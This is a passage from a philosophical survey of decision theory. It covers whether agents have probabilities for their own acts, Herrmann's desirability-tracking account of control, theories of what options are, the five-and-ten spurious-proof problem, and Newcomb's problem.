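### Whether act probabilities do any work

Spohn's argument from parsimony, which does not depend on bets, is that a model of a decision should contain only what helps to determine the choice. Probabilities for acts do not help, so the model should leave them out.

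The claim that probabilities for one's own acts do not help is nearly true even of Jeffrey's theory. If the walker's confidence that she will take her umbrella rises from 50 to 90 per cent and nothing else changes, taking it is still worth 5 and leaving it 4. The value of each act depends on how likely rain is given that act, not on how likely the act is. Herrmann admits that P(A) has a "fairly underwhelming" role in the formula U(A) = v(A) / P(A).

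Hájek finds a larger role for act probabilities in causal decision theory. Suppose you can take one of two boxes. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put £100 in the box he expected you to leave. Under a causal rule, you ask how likely it is that the money is already in each box. If you are 80 per cent sure that you will take the left box, the probability that the money is there is

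0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26,

so the right box looks better. But as you become more inclined to take the right box, the left one starts to look better. Skyrms built a theory of deliberation around this kind of feedback, in which an agent repeatedly revises her act probabilities until they settle. Here they settle at 0.5.

Levi does not count problems of this kind as proper decision problems. The predictor's reliability and your opinion about where he put the money together imply a probability for your own choice, and Levi denies that you can have one. Excluding these problems is a serious drawback of his thesis, since a person could face two such boxes and have to choose.

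Joyce defends act probabilities even if they have no use of their own. He thinks that to explain why an agent performs an act, we need her probability that her deliberation will end in a decision to perform it. For her to see the act as up to her, she must also believe that such a decision would bring it about. An agent with both beliefs also has a probability for the act. Rabinowicz suggests more modestly that an agent can use act probabilities to save time, by thinking less about options she is unlikely to take.

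Act probabilities matter for more than choosing an act, since how desirable rain is to the walker depends on how likely she is to take her umbrella. She does not choose the weather, so Spohn can leave the desirability of rain out of a model of her choice. But Herrmann wants a model of everything she believes and desires, and keeping the model of choice simple is no reason to omit part of that. Hájek quotes a similar point from Elliott, that Savage's theory makes no use of the utilities of events, but it would be unreasonable to infer from this that people do not care which events happen.

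Spohn accepts more of this than his 1977 remark suggests. In his talk, he says that once the walker has found the best option, she can easily predict that she will take it. He means that the prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it. Levi likewise allows that an agent could coherently have probabilities for her options, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that disagreements on the subject are often terminological, and that Joyce's position depends on how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". This seems right about much of the dispute over usefulness, but Levi has another argument that does not depend on whether act probabilities are useful.

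### The argument from vacuity

Herrmann considers this the strongest argument against act probabilities. It runs as follows:

1. If an agent has probabilities for her present options, she must give probability zero to every option that it would be irrational to choose.
2. An option to which she gives probability zero is no longer available to her.
3. So every available option is one that she may rationally choose.
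4. But principles of rational choice should sometimes rule out an available option, or they would be empty.

Levi concludes that she should have no probabilities for her options while she is deliberating.

He supports the opening premise with his betting argument, but Herrmann uses a 1979 argument by the philosopher Frederic Schick to show that the premise does not depend on bets. If the walker knows her options and how she ranks them, is sure that she will choose the best, and will not change her mind, she can deduce that she will take the umbrella. Schick adds that she need not think herself rational, as long as she knows what rule she follows.

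Hájek questions several of the steps. A rational agent may reasonably doubt that she is rational. Even if she is certain that she will choose the best option, she may need time to find out which one it is, and until then she can give more than one option positive probability. If an ideal agent saw the answer immediately, her rationality would leave her no room to deliberate. Hájek also denies that an option becomes unavailable when the agent is certain she will not choose it. Someone who is certain that she will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white.

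Joyce has a more specific reason for denying that an act with probability zero is unavailable. If you are certain that you will not cross a bridge because it is closed, you can ignore crossing it, since nothing you decide will open it. But if the bridge is open and you are certain only because you have decided not to cross, you could still change your mind, and your evidence about what you will do would then change too. Joyce concludes that an agent may have to take an option seriously even when she is sure she will not choose it.

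Herrmann thinks both replies violate austerity, because they give the agent the power to do things she is certain she will not do. He also finds the appeal to self-doubt unsatisfying, since an agent who knew she was rational would then have no choice. Bolker's theory itself makes acts of probability zero unavailable. Only ⊥ has probability zero, so once the walker is certain of taking her umbrella, leaving it is no longer a separate proposition she can rank.

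### Between the two camps

Herrmann accepts Levi's conclusion about the end of deliberation, when the agent has taken in all her information. At that point she gives the act she prefers a probability of 1. Like Joyce, however, he thinks she can be uncertain until then.

Suppose the walker is about to check the weather forecast. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it will predict rain, which would raise her probability for rain to 0.8. Otherwise, her probability will fall to 0.2. Leaving the umbrella will be worth 2 if the forecast predicts rain and 8 if it does not, while taking it is worth 5 either way. She therefore expects to take it if the forecast predicts rain and to leave it otherwise. Her probability for taking it is 2/3 before she checks and will be 1 or 0 afterward.

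The friend's bets fit the same pattern. News of a good enough bet makes leaving the umbrella both more desirable and more probable, and Herrmann bases his account of control on this connection. He can therefore agree that bets disturb what they measure without giving up act probabilities. He thinks that Spohn and Levi violate richness by leaving some of the agent's beliefs out of the model, and that Joyce and Hájek violate austerity by adding powers to it.

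The drawback is that the walker never simply picks one of several open options. Before the forecast she is waiting to learn something, and afterwards the matter is settled. Levi distinguishes rational agents, who apply the principles of choice to their own options, from rational automata, whose behaviour merely fits those principles. Herrmann accepts that on his view we may see ourselves only as automata, and suggests that naturalism may require this.

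Herrmann's account also treats deliberation as learning, which is only part of what people ordinarily mean by deliberation. A walker who has read the forecast but has not yet worked out that 5 is more than 2 still has some deliberating to do, and Hájek's reply to Levi depends on people like her. Herrmann's ideal agent is never in that position, because she has no limits on her reasoning. His answer to Levi therefore works for an agent who is waiting for information, but does not yet cover one who still has to reason from what she already knows.

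A harder case is a runner who is considering a marathon but has evidence that she may give up even if she decides to run it. The philosopher Katia Vavova uses this example, which comes from Berislav Marušić, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek. She argues that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the opposing view and a deep puzzle that every agent faces. Herrmann takes Vavova's point to be that an agent struggles to avoid being irrational when her evidence conflicts with her view of herself as a decision-maker. He sees no special puzzle here, because the runner has only partial control over whether she runs. His account describes her beliefs well enough, but leaves open how far she should let the evidence discourage her.

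### What the framework would lose

Spohn and Levi both allow some self-prediction. Spohn restricts his principle to the acts "presently at issue", and Levi allows an agent to predict her own future choices just as she predicts other people's. The walker can therefore predict whether she will take an umbrella next Tuesday by predicting what she will believe and want then. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn seems in 1978 to have considered extending the principle to future acts. That would be disastrous for a theory whose only objects are propositions, because the walker could have no probability for keeping a promise next month, and richness would fail for most of what she believes about her own life.

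If the principle applies only to the present choice, the walker can still compare her options. Rabinowicz suggests a version of Jeffrey's theory in which the agent has probabilities for consequences given her acts, but none for the acts themselves. The walker can then still work out that taking her umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it 4. Levi accepts theories of this kind. He also accepts treating acts as propositions, since he thinks the same proposition can be an act in one decision problem and a state in another. But he objects to assigning unconditional probabilities to all of them, and says that if deliberation crowds out prediction, Jeffrey's approach is "unacceptable" as a logic of decision.

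Much of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory would have to change, however. Even ⊤ would no longer have a definite desirability. If the walker is equally likely to take or leave her umbrella, ⊤ is worth 4.5 to her, but without probabilities for her acts we can say only that it is worth between 4 and 5. Bolker's theorem also gives a probability to every proposition in the algebra, so Rabinowicz thinks the theorem's conditions on preference would have to be much weaker.

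An agent that had no probabilities for its own acts would also lack probabilities for some propositions that are not about its acts. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, certain that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for her worrying.

Conditional probabilities can cause the reverse problem, because several of them together may imply a probability for an act. In the case of the twins, you are 90 per cent sure that your twin will do whatever you do. Suppose that if you learned what she was going to do, you would also be 90 per cent sure that you would do the same. Let x be your probability for acting nice yourself and y your probability for her acting nice. The laws of probability then require that

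x = 0.9y + 0.1(1 − y) and y = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x),

and the only solution is x = y = 0.5. Someone who wants to avoid a probability for her own act must therefore also give up some of these conditional beliefs.

A further problem concerns how beliefs change over time. Hájek points out that an agent may have a probability this afternoon for choosing red wine at dinner, lose it when she starts to deliberate, and get a new one once she has decided. The usual rule for learning from evidence covers changing a probability, but not losing one or acquiring one where she had none. Rabinowicz adds that she may still have the evidence she based her earlier probability on, and remember how she arrived at it.

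He suggests a milder reading that avoids this difficulty. Perhaps the walker, as a believer, keeps her probability for taking the umbrella but does not use it when she chooses. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory can then keep its whole algebra and a probability for every proposition in it. Her choice would not change, because the probability of an act does not affect its value as long as she gives both acts a nonzero probability.

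## What makes a proposition an option

Before the walker can decide whether to take her umbrella, she has to regard taking it as something she can choose. Jeffrey's theory does not explain how she comes to regard it that way. Her algebra contains the propositions "I take the umbrella" and "it rains", each with a probability and a desirability, but nothing in the theory distinguishes the one that is up to her.

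Her preferences alone cannot determine which propositions are options for her. In her original table, the best row was "she leaves it and it stays dry", worth 10. If she tried to make true whatever she would most like to learn, she would have to prevent the rain, which she can't do. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It has a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which anyone ought now to bring it about.

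Jeffrey's theory has no account of the agent's power to make a proposition true, so those who use it specify the acts themselves. Herrmann cites the decision rule in Ahmed's work, under which the agent chooses from a given list of options the one that would be the best news. If the modeller writes the list, the model again relies on an outside viewpoint, even though everything on the list is an ordinary proposition.

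Herrmann sees this as the last step in a longer development. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived an agent's utilities from her preferences but took probabilities as given. Savage derived the probabilities too, and Jeffrey did without Savage's impossible acts. Jeffrey still took what the agent controls as given, and Herrmann tries to derive that from her beliefs and desires as well.

### Desirability tracking

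Herrmann proposes that an agent takes a proposition to be up to her when its probability tracks its desirability. If she learns something that makes one alternative better, that alternative should also become more likely.

Suppose the walker now thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her as before, and leaving it is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in dry weather. She texts a neighbour who is already outside. The neighbour always tells the truth but answers only half the time, whatever the weather.

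| | Probability of rain | Value of taking | Value of leaving | Probability that she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she texts | 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 0.2 |
| The neighbour says it is raining | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The neighbour says it is dry | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| No answer | 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The values in this table depend only on the weather. Before she texts, her probability for taking the umbrella is 0.2, because that is the chance that it is raining and the neighbour says so.

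Unlike the umbrella, a free indoor table at the café is outside her control. Rain would make a free table more desirable, but hearing that it is raining does not make her more confident of finding one.

To state the condition exactly, let L(E) be the proposition that the agent learns E and nothing else, where E is always true if she learns it. A partition is *strongly desirability tracking* if for each member A there is some E she might learn such that

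- U(A ∧ E) > U(B ∧ E) for every other member B;
- P(A | L(E)) = 1.

In addition, any proposition E she might learn that makes a member the most desirable must make that member certain. Herrmann offers this as the mark of complete control. E can be ⊤, in which case she learns nothing.

For taking the umbrella, E is "it is raining". Taking it in the rain is worth 5 and leaving it in the rain 0. Given L(E), that she learns it is raining, she is certain to take it, but given only E the chance is 50 per cent, because the neighbour may not answer. If the neighbour always answered, she would never leave it in the rain, so "I leave it and it rains" would be ⊥ and have no desirability to compare with that of taking it in the rain.

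That problem does arise for leaving the umbrella. The walker never takes it in dry weather, so E cannot be "it is dry". Herrmann uses ⊤ instead. She leaves the umbrella in all dry weather (probability 0.6) and in rain that the neighbour does not report (0.2), so the news that she leaves it is worth (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.8 = 7.5, which is more than 5. If she learns nothing, she is certain to leave it. Both members pass, so the partition is strongly tracking.

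The condition requires one alternative to be strictly better. If the walker has two equally good umbrellas, one red and one blue, thinking about them will not determine which she takes. Herrmann would say that taking an umbrella may be up to her, but which one she takes is not.

### Partial control

Often an agent can only make a proposition more likely. Jeffrey called this *trying* when there are two alternatives, and compared it to uncertain observation. A glance through a misted window may raise the walker's probability for rain without making her certain. Similarly, trying to remember her umbrella may raise the probability that she takes it without making it certain that she will.

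To describe trying, Herrmann weakens the second part of the condition to P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E). The condition uses P(A | E) as the baseline because E might make A more likely in some other way. For example, rain might make the walker more likely to take her umbrella because a housemate hands it to her at the door, and this should not count as her doing.

Suppose she is absent-minded. If the neighbour answers, she does what she intends nine times out of ten. If the neighbour doesn't answer, she intends to leave the umbrella and does so eight times out of ten. When it rains, she therefore takes it with probability 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2, and learning that it is raining raises this to 0.9. When it is dry, she leaves it with probability 0.85, and learning that it is dry raises this to 0.9. She has partial control over the umbrella.

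With three or more alternatives, which Jeffrey called *probabilistic acts*, it is not enough for the best one to become more likely. Suppose three alternatives are worth 10, 8 and 0. If their probabilities change from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the best becomes more likely, but the average value falls from 7.8 to 5.6. Herrmann therefore adds the condition that no other alternative may become more likely, so P(B | L(E)) ≤ P(B | E) for every other alternative B.

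Herrmann also defines a "surgical" version, in which U(A ∧ E) = U(A ∧ L(E)). Learning then makes the agent better off only by changing what she is likely to do. The walker meets this requirement because taking the umbrella in the rain is worth 5 whether or not the neighbour told her about the rain. She would not meet it if the neighbour charged for answers, or if the answer also helped her decide about tomorrow's picnic. He does not require every case of control to be surgical, because agents often learn things that are useful more than once.

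The loosest version, *blackbox desirability promoting*, uses no partition. It covers an agent who expects to make things better for herself but cannot say how. It requires that U(L(E)) > U(E) for every proposition E she might learn. When the walker has complete control, she meets this condition for rain. Rain is worth 2.5 to her, because she gets wet half the time, but learning that it is raining is worth 5.

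The walker's case is a counterexample to Herrmann's claim that the other forms of tracking all satisfy the blackbox condition. Learning that it is dry is worth 10 to her, which is no more than dry weather itself. Getting no answer is worth 6, which is less than the 7 that ⊤ is worth, because she has missed a chance to learn something useful. An answer of some kind is worth 8 to her, which is more than no answer. Herrmann acknowledges that an agent can also satisfy the condition without any control if she simply enjoys knowing things.

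### Reflection and chance

Herrmann models his approach on the principle of reflection, which relates an agent's current beliefs to the beliefs she expects to have later. On one version, her current probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The walker has a 0.2 chance of becoming certain that it is raining, a 0.3 chance of becoming certain that it is dry, and a 0.5 chance of keeping her probability of 0.4 for rain. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, which equals her current probability.

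The philosopher Simon Huttegger treats reflection as a diagnostic test. An agent whose beliefs fail it does not expect to respond rationally to what she learns, though an agent whose beliefs pass might still have other reasons to doubt her future rationality. Herrmann wants tracking to work the same way. An agent who thinks she is rational and in control should pass, so failing would show that she does not see herself as in control.

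His other model is Bruno de Finetti's treatment of chance, which Skyrms developed. De Finetti did not believe that a bent coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, though we ordinarily say it does. He proved that if the order of the results in a series of tosses makes no difference to how probable someone thinks they are, she behaves as if she believed in an unknown chance. Chance can then be a feature of her uncertainty, without any corresponding fact about the coin.

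Herrmann says the same about control. In any single possible world, the walker either takes her umbrella or does not, and no alternative is open in that world. Control appears only in how her probabilities are spread over many worlds. He thus avoids giving her the power to do what she is certain she will not do.

### Control without tracking

Strong tracking is a poor test even for complete control. Suppose the walker again thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. She then takes the umbrella by default and leaves it only if the neighbour says it is dry. She fails the test, although she has as much control as before.

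She now leaves the umbrella only when she knows it is dry, so the news that she leaves it is worth 10, while the news that she takes it is still worth 5. If the neighbour does not answer, leaving is therefore the better alternative under the condition, yet she is certain to take the umbrella. Nothing else she might learn helps. If she learns that it is dry, leaving is again better, and if she learns that it is raining, the two alternatives cannot be compared, because she never leaves the umbrella in the rain.

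The condition fails because the desirability of an act includes what the act reveals about the agent's reasons for it. Leaving the umbrella looks good because it is a sign that the neighbour has reported dry weather. One could instead compare the two acts on the supposition that the neighbour has not answered, where taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, but this works only if the agent might then leave it by mistake. If she is certain not to leave it, leaving it is already ⊥ on that supposition.

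This looks like a fault in the formula more than in the idea behind it. The walker's probabilities do follow what is best for her given what she knows, but the formula fails to reflect this because it compares the wrong desirabilities.

### Tracking without control

Herrmann leaves open whether tracking is sufficient for control, though he later proceeds as if it were. A coincidence shows that it is not, at least for a single decision. Suppose the walker has lent her umbrella to a friend and is going to sit outside a café. The neighbour sends every answer to the café owner too, and the owner puts up the awning only when told that it is raining. Sitting under the awning is worth 5 to the walker, sitting without it is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in dry weather, and there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. These numbers are the same as for the umbrella, so "the awning is up" passes the same test,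 although the walker does not control the awning.

Any test based only on probabilities and desirabilities would give the same result in both cases. Herrmann's best reply is that this kind of coincidence would disappear in a richer model. If the walker learned that she was about to catch a cold, she might want the awning up even in dry weather, but the owner would not put it up for her. The condition covers everything she thinks she might learn, so one such possibility is enough for the awning to fail it.

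This reply fails if a third party is helpful enough. Suppose the walker's sister reads all the walker's messages, knows exactly what she likes, and always packs the walker's bag in the way that is best given what the walker has learned. If the sister would do as she was asked, the walker could reasonably say that the contents of the bag were up to her, as they would be if she had a servant. But if the sister would pack the bag the same way whatever the walker decided, only the sister is in control. In both cases, the walker's beliefs about what is in the bag track what is best for her equally well.

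Herrmann considers two additions that might exclude such cases. One comes from Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that an agent's present choices are, for her, irrelevant to anything in the past. Herrmann thinks this is too restrictive. If it were added to a test that the agent passes before she has learned anything, it would exclude taking the umbrella, since doing so is a sure sign that the neighbour has reported rain.

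The other addition is causal and replaces P(A | L(E)) with the probability that the agent's learning E would make A true. This excludes the awning, because the walker's learning about the rain does not cause the owner to act. It does not exclude the sister if she reads the messages over the walker's shoulder, because the walker's learning then causes her to pack the bag.

Excluding the sister requires that the walker's own deliberation make the difference. Joyce has a condition of this kind, which requires the agent to believe that her decision would bring the act about. The walker can hold this belief herself, so adding the condition need not bring back an outside viewpoint. But control would then depend on which propositions describe her deliberation, as well as on the pattern of her probabilities and desirabilities.

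Wishful thinking does not by itself make the weather pass the test, because the test uses the walker's present conditional probabilities. Suppose she now thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of dry weather, but would become 80 per cent sure of it if she learned that a friend was coming to her picnic, just because she would then want dry weather more. If she does not now think that her friend's coming would make dry weather more likely, her probability for dry weather given that she learns the friend is coming is still 0.6.

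She might instead already believe that the weather changes to suit her, so that it is more likely to stay dry if she learns that her friend is coming, and more likely to rain if she learns that her seedlings need water. Propositions about the weather can then pass Herrmann's test for being options. The account implies that she takes herself to control the weather, which seems right, since it describes what she believes she can do. An adviser who wanted to know what she can actually do would need another theory.

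### Options as decisions

Hedden instead asks what an option must be for a theory to specify what an agent ought to do, given her uncertainty. He sets three requirements. The agent must be able to make the option true, she must believe that she is able to, and any agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

His example is a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 0 and being swept away −50, and that she gives herself a 70 per cent chance of getting across if she tries. Since "I ford the creek" entails that she gets across, its desirability is 10. The desirability of "I decide to ford the creek" is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8.

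Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now. He thinks that on any attractive account, which decisions she can make will depend on her beliefs and desires. The philosopher Michael Bratman, for example, holds that a person can decide to do anything unless she believes she would not carry out the decision.

This also prevents a modeller from changing the advice by dividing the options differently. In a standard puzzle, a professor can accept or decline an invitation to write an article. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it, which he believes would happen if he accepted. If his options are accepting and declining, he ought to decline. If they are accepting and writing, accepting and not writing, and declining, he ought to accept and write. Hedden counts only the decisions the professor can make now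 as options. On Bratman's account, the professor cannot decide to accept and write, because he believes he would not carry out that decision, so he ought to decide to decline.

For an agent modelled from within, treating decisions as options is a clear improvement on a list supplied by the modeller. Decisions are propositions about the agent, so they can belong to her algebra, and her beliefs and desires determine which of them are available. But she has to recognise some of her mental events as decisions, and the theorist has to say what it takes to be able to make one. Herrmann's account needs neither, although the case of the sister suggests that it may need something similar.

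Whether an agent has the actual ability Hedden requires also depends on facts outside her mind. He considers a demon, borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who watches a person's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision. Two people with the same beliefs and desires could then differ in which decisions they are able to make. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to someone whom such a demon would obstruct. This keeps his three requirements consistent, but the agent cannot tell by introspection whether the theory applies to her.

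### Options that describe nothing

A stricter view, which Howard Sobel defended, requires an agent to be certain that she can make each of her options true. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that this requirement is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose you have two berries, one a blueberry and the other poisonous, and cannot tell which is which. You can be certain that one of your choices would lead you to eat the blueberry, but you cannot simply choose "I eat the blueberry".

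The requirement is too strong because people are rarely entitled to be certain of what they can do. Schwarz is nearly sure he can raise his arms, but there is a small chance he is paralysed. If "I raise my arms" were one of his options, it would probably be better news than not raising them, just because it would rule out paralysis, but his wish not to be paralysed is no reason to raise his arms.

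Treating decisions rather than acts as options does not remove the difficulty, since a person can be unsure what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to make a particular decision. Ordinary descriptions of decisions are also too coarse. Jeffrey imagined a marksman who adjusts his stance to the wind and to the quality of his rifle. He has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different positions, but "I decide to shoot at the target" describes them all. He would not understand a description precise enough to distinguish them, in terms of the forces in his joints.

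Jeffrey himself treated an option as a set of probabilities for different outcomes. A robot, for instance, might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying where it is with probability 0.2. Schwarz thinks this is partly right but asks where the probabilities come from. They should change when the robot learns that the floor is slippery, and a fixed list of options does not explain how.

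Schwarz therefore adds new propositions to the agent's algebra. Whenever an agent chooses, her beliefs and desires bring about an internal state that controls what she does, such as a motor command in a robot. For each such control state X, Schwarz introduces a primitive proposition X*. X* is logically independent of every ordinary proposition, and its content is neither a physical description of X nor "I decide to move left". If the agent's deliberation selects X*, she becomes certain of X*, and this brings X about.

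X* guides her choice because she has learned what tends to follow from it. Suppose the robot's command for moving left always works on a dry floor and works half the time on a slippery one. The robot thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the floor is slippery, so the probability that it moves left given X* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it learns that the floor is slippery, this falls to 0.5. Ordinary learning changes what the robot expects from X*, but the option stays the same.

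These additions are compatible with Bolker's mathematics. Combining a complete atomless algebra with finitely many alternatives of this kind gives another complete atomless algebra, in which each X* can still be divided according to the weather or anything else. The theorem requires only that the agent rank the propositions, not that they describe the world.

They fit Jeffrey's philosophy less well. Jeffrey treated a choice as an ordinary event in nature, and Schwarz concludes that this is not quite right. In the agent's mind, her options are connected with natural events only by probabilities she has learned. He suggests this might explain why people tend to think of their choices as interventions from outside the natural order.

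Schwarz's agent can therefore learn the effects of her options, but not which options she has. A complete model has to specify her control states and give her a proposition for each. For a robot with a fixed set of motor commands, this list is not arbitrary, because it reflects how the robot is built. But such a robot has a controller much like Alexei's, whereas Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has no well-defined output channel.

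## Impossible acts, counterfactuals and the choice of decision rule

An agent can lose an option by becoming certain that she won't take it. Suppose the walker knows that she always takes her umbrella under a grey sky, and she sees that the sky is grey. Her probability for leaving the umbrella is then zero, so "I leave the umbrella" becomes ⊥, and Jeffrey's formula gives it a desirability of 0/0, which is undefined.

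Austerity requires the model to contain only what the agent thinks possible, so it must exclude leaving her umbrella behind if she is certain she will take it. But richness requires the model to include all her reasoning, and she may still think that she would get wet if she left the umbrella. That thought may even be why she always takes it. The model cannot include the thought without evaluating an act that austerity excludes, so the two requirements conflict for an agent who knows herself well.

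### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show why this matters with a choice that should be easy. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it thinks it might take either bill, and is sure of getting whichever it takes, Jeffrey's formula gives the acts values of 5 and 10, and the agent takes the ten. But if it is already certain that it will take the five, the desirability of taking the ten is undefined, and the agent cannot find out that it is making a mistake.

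An agent could become certain of what it will do by knowing its own source code. Under the laws of probability, every logical truth has probability 1, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own program also knows what the program will do. An agent with limited reasoning power may also work out what its program will do.

Demski and Garrabrant's main example uses proofs instead of probabilities. The agent is a program with access to its own code and its environment's. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. The environment pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

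If the agent searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the five, although one would expect it to find none and take the ten. This happens because in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let S be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
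2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.
5. So S does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

The agent is right that "if I take the ten, I get $0", but only because it does not take the ten. Thinking longer does not correct the error, and neither does experience, because the agent never tries the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

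They also consider an agent that searches for proofs of what each act leads to, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better act. In this simple environment it takes the ten, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the environment behaves the same way and is harder to predict, the legitimate proof gets longer while the spurious one stays short, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

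An agent that follows Jeffrey's formula would not make exactly this mistake. Conditional probability does not treat every "if" with a false condition as true, so the agent would have no opinion about taking the ten, rather than a mistaken one. That is harmless if the agent became certain of its choice by comparing the two bills while it was still unsure what it would do. On Herrmann's account of deliberation, agents become certain in this way. His agents are ideal reasoners, but he allows in a footnote that the result of an unfinished calculation can be among the things they have yet to learn. The five-and-ten problem is a difficulty for his account when the certainty comes from somewhere else, such as a bad starting assumption that the agent will take the five.

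### Keeping every act possible

The obvious remedy is to keep the agent from ever being fully certain what it will do. Even a program that knows its own code cannot be sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail.

This makes the desirability of every act well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose the agent will take the five unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and it expects such damage to cost it $1,000 in other ways. Taking the ten is then a sure sign of damage, so its desirability is 10 − 1,000 = −990, and the agent takes the five. Nothing here violates Bolker's axioms. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) likewise notes that conditioning on an act is sometimes undefined and, where it is defined, can still reflect irrelevant correlations with whatever might make the agent perform the act. Uncertainty does not necessarily prevent spurious proofs either. An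 agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

A stronger remedy is to make the agent try each act now and then, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. An agent that faces similar choices often enough will sometimes take the ten and see that it gets $10. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

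Exploration requires an agent to sometimes choose badly on purpose, and it can also mislead the agent about the consequences of an act. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and will reject anyone who would routinely steal. He may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing. The explorer who steals at random therefore finds that stealing turns out well, although she would not have got the job if she were a habitual thief. If she steals only when exploring, the desirability of stealing is just the desirability of stealing at random.

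*Coherent Care*, an essay by Abram Demski, considers two related repairs for agents that follow Jeffrey's evidential rule. One is to accept that the agent never chooses an act it gives probability zero. Anyone who sets the agent's starting beliefs can then force it to do anything, by giving every other act probability zero. Demski thinks this is a real defect, because something similar happens to agents that learn. An agent that wrongly expects an unfamiliar act to be catastrophic avoids it, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the belief.

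The other repair is to give the agent a "trembling hand", so that it performs every act with some small probability, and to evaluate each act as that probability shrinks towards zero. Demski prefers this because it resembles learning from experience. But in the limit an act has probability zero and still has a desirability, which Bolker's algebra does not allow.

Another approach lets the agent work out what would happen if it took each bill without relying on how likely it is to do so. People seem to do something like this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 can imagine holding the $5 instead. If she also thinks about herself, she may predict something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still sees that the $5 is worse. However, these judgements are about acts the agent is certain it will not perform, so they violate austerity. For a program that can prove what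 it will do, such acts are logically impossible, and most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover logical impossibilities.

### Counterfactuals as lessons for next time

A reply in the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends austerity by arguing that much apparently counterfactual talk is really about future choices. In its example, you repeatedly choose between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing. After entering a room, you learn what was in both, then move on to a new pair. If you entered room A and found nothing, you might say, "I should have entered room B." According to the reply, the useful part of this thought is the information it gives about the next pair.

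Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the money is always on the same side, and otherwise a fair coin decides its place each time. At first you think each room is equally likely to contain the money, so entering either is worth $50. Once you learn that the money was in room B, your probability that it will be on that side again is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Entering the next room on that side is now worth $75, and entering the other $25. You have learned everything you need from your mistake without working out the value of having entered room B.

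This is a good account of regret but, as conceded in the reply, it does not cover every use of counterfactuals. It does not help the agent that takes the five, because that agent needs to evaluate the ten before it chooses. If the agent is also certain that it will take the five next time, "I take the ten next time" is ⊥ as well. The account works for the rooms because you still think you might enter either of the next two.

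### Newcomb's problem

Even when every act is possible, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not determine which one an agent should choose. Newcomb's problem is the clearest example. You can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected you to take both.

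| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) works out the evidential values for a predictor who is never wrong, which are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. Suppose instead that he is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever you choose. Then

U(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

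U(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

The evidential rule therefore recommends taking one box. A causal rule recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If x is your probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000x and taking both is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever x is.

An agent can follow either rule with the same algebra, probabilities and desirabilities. The rules differ only in which probabilities they use as weights. The causal rule also avoids the cosmic-ray mistake, because taking the ten does not cause the damage. Still, adopting the framework because it suits an agent inside the world does not settle how many boxes to take.

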